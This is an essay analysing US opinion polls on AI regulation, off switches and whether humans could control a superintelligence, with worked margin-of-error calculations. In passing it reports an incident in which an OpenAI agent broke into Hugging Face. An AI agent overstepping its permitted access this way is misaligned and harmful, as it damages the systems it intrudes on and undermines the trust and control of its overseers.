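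Demand for regulation may have grown slightly. In Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share of respondents who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked a similar question of 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July, and 68% said the government had done too little. The figure was 65% four months earlier, a difference that could be due to chance. The interviews ended two days before OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and two months before the public heard of the Medicare breach.

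Opinion on new data centres in people's own area moved much faster, with opposition rising from 49% to 61% in the same four months. People can see a data centre, and it may raise their electricity bills. If an AI system caused harm that voters could see, their views on control might also change within months.

The older evidence on whom people trust is hard to compare with the new. GovAI (2019), a research centre on AI governance, found that Americans trusted technology companies more than the government to manage AI. In Verasight's June 2026 survey, three times as many people gave the final say on safety to the government as to companies. This apparent reversal may not be a change of opinion, because people may accept that a government they distrust should have the final say, as they do with criminal courts. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, the technology industry was the most popular single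 choice to oversee AI, at 28%, but 61% chose some part of government (26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president).

The belief that humans would lose control is not new either. AI Impacts, a research group that collects AI surveys, lists an older poll in which 51% thought humans would be unable to control AI. That is ten points below the 61% figure, but the older poll asked about AI in general and did not define a superintelligence, so the difference may not reflect any change in opinion.

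### How the question shapes the answer

Some survey respondents agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement. In a Pew experiment, 55% agreed that the best way to ensure peace is through military strength. When other people had to choose between that statement and one in favour of diplomacy, only 33% chose military strength. The AI Policy Institute asked people whether they agreed with three statements about control, without giving an opposing view. None of the statements mentioned, for example, that China might build a superintelligence while American companies waited. Support for the idea behind them is probably still broad, since no more than 8% disagreed with any of them, but the 86% figure likely overestimates how many people would still support an off switch after hearing arguments against it.

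When a poll offers two options, support for one depends on the other, so a single result can mislead. The AI Policy Institute asked about a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's systems. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safety measures to the ban by 66% to 21%.

Agreement with a broad statement can also hide partisan differences. The AI Policy Institute calls these differences negligible, and the two parties were only five points apart on the off switch. But in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. Annenberg found that 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Most voters in both parties would like an off switch, but they may disagree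 along party lines when Congress has to decide who controls it and how much it can cost.

Definitions matter a great deal in these polls because nobody has seen an AI much more capable than humans. Bryson Gillette defined superintelligence as better than humans at strategy and persuasion, so a thoughtful respondent could conclude from the definition alone that it would outmanoeuvre its overseers. The AI Policy Institute asked about AI "smarter than humans" without saying at what. Others have asked about AI in general. In a 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll described by Futurism, 67% of respondents believed AI would have consequences beyond our control. Someone could believe this and still expect governments to control AI, since cars and the internet have also had such consequences and governments can regulate them quite well.

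Wording can also make a use of AI seem more acceptable. Respondents to Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) were sceptical about AI in war when asked about it in the abstract. They were then told that AI had helped the US military identify 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours, a pace that would otherwise have been impossible, and more supported this use than opposed it. The question presented the speed as an achievement and did not mention the school in Minab.

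Several of these surveys had sponsors who want a particular policy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence before it is safe, commissioned Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The institute reports that 64% of the 2,000 adults surveyed wanted an immediate pause in advanced AI until it is proven safe. Such sponsorship does not make a survey false, but sponsors choose which questions to ask and which results to put in the headline. Publishing the full wording, as the AI Policy Institute did, lets anyone look for bias.

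Some opinion research aims only to find out what persuades people. In August 2026 the research firm Engagious (2026) tested messages about AI risk. It recommended that campaigners start with familiar problems such as jobs and harm to children, move on to the OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face, then describe future catastrophes, and finally propose remedies that include a "kill switch". A poll that covered these topics in that order would probably find more support for a kill switch than one that asked about it first.

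The Program for Public Consultation (2025) instead presented both sides before asking for respondents' views. It first explained that some AI experts fear highly autonomous programs that humans cannot control, and then that other experts disagree. Most of the public has had no such briefing, so these respondents are less typical, but their answers are closer to what voters might think after a national debate.

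A pollster could ask the missing question by combining some of these methods. She might describe an AI that is better than the best experts at nearly every intellectual task, then ask half the sample how likely it is that "the US government" could shut it down if it had to, and ask the other half the same question about "humans", to see whether people distinguish the two. She should ask what people expect before asking what they want, and allow "don't know" as an answer, since many people might choose it on a subject this unfamiliar.

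### What the margin of error leaves out

Pollsters usually report a margin of error, which covers the luck involved in choosing whom to interview. For a simple random sample, the usual formula is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where n is the number of people and p is the share who gave an answer. The 1.96 makes the margin wide enough to include the true figure in 95% of samples. The margin is largest when p is 0.5, and pollsters normally quote that case. For 1,007 people it is

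1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,007) ≈ 0.031

or ±3.1 percentage points. The AI Policy Institute reports ±4.2 for its 1,007 voters, because it weighted their answers. Suppose a sample has only a third as many young men as it should. The pollster can count each of them three times, but then one eccentric young man counts three times as well, so the result is less reliable than the number of interviews suggests. The formula gives the size of a simple random sample that would have a margin of 4.2 points:

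n = 0.25 × (1.96 / 0.042)² ≈ 544

Weighting reduced the survey's statistical precision by nearly half. The margin of error for the 86% result on the off switch is about ±2.9 points, smaller than it would be for a result near 50%. For a comparison between the parties, the margin is around 7 points, so the five-point gap between Democrats and Republicans on the off switch could easily be chance.

The same calculation works for other surveys. A March poll by Napolitan News Service (2026) asked how closely voters followed news of the government's own AI. It is included because its sample was almost the same size as the AI Policy Institute's.

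| Survey | People | Margin if simple random | Reported margin | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 | ±3.1 | ±4.2 | 544 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 1,320 | ±2.7 | ±3.5 | 790 |
| CBS News, May 2026 | 2,064 | ±2.2 | ±2.7 | 1,317 |
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | 2,000 | ±2.2 | ±2.2 | 2,000 |
| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | 1,000 | ±3.1 | ±3.1 | 1,000 |

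Bryson Gillette also weighted its 2025 sample, but it reported the margin of error for an unweighted random sample. A smaller margin may therefore mean only that the pollster did not account for weighting.

A survey's margin of error doesn't account for people the survey could never have reached. Annenberg uses a probability-based panel, recruited at random, while the AI Policy Institute uses opt-in panels, whose members volunteer, often for small payments. Weighting can correct for having too few young men, but not if the young men who join panels think differently about AI from those who don't. Some members also click through without reading, so the institute gave less weight to people who failed its attention checks. In 2023 it had YouGov repeat some of its questions, with similar results, although YouGov's panel is made up of volunteers too.

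Differences between pollsters can be larger than the margins of error. In January, 59% of voters told Fox News that AI was moving too fast. YouGov (2026) found 71% in May, and the AP-NORC poll found 64% in October. The pollsters worded their questions and recruited their samples differently, so opinion may hardly have changed despite the apparent rise and fall.

### What public opinion is evidence of

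A large majority can be good evidence that something is true. In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if each person is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and they judge independently, the majority of a large group is very likely to be right. With 1,001 people who each have a 52% chance of being right, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If each has a 48% chance, the majority is wrong about 90% of the time.

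The 61% who expect humans to lose control of a superintelligence have not been shown to meet either condition. Nobody knows whether the average person's judgement is better than a coin toss, because nobody has built a superintelligence to test it against. Their judgements are not independent either, since many have watched the same films and read the same news. Annenberg also found that 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Using a chatbot every day teaches people little about whether a state could contain a superintelligence, but it might well influence their answers.

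Polls are much better evidence about what the public would let a government do. Congress could probably require an off switch or give officials power to block a dangerous model without much public resistance. Support for keeping the model blocked is less certain, because none of the poll questions asked people to give up anything they use. A government that plans to rely on shutdown would learn more by asking how many days people would accept without a particular service, and by repeating the question as they come to depend on it.

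Voters might also choose to give control away. In 2025 the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, and the pollster Rasmussen asked likely voters aged 18 to 39 whether, assuming AI continued to improve, they would support a proposal to "take power away from most human lawmakers" and let an advanced AI control most public policy. The Washington Times (2025) reports that 41% would. Heartland's Donald Kendal attributed the result to young people's belief that the current system is failing them. Some of the 41% may have been expressing dissatisfaction with politicians more than support for AI. They might also want an off switch, as most young voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey did. Still, elected leaders who resist handing decisions to AI may not always have public support.

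In Bryson Gillette's September survey, 61% of respondents expected little or no control over a superintelligence. That figure measures what people believe, which does not affect whether control is possible. The survey would have found the same 61% if engineers had secretly discovered a reliable method in August.
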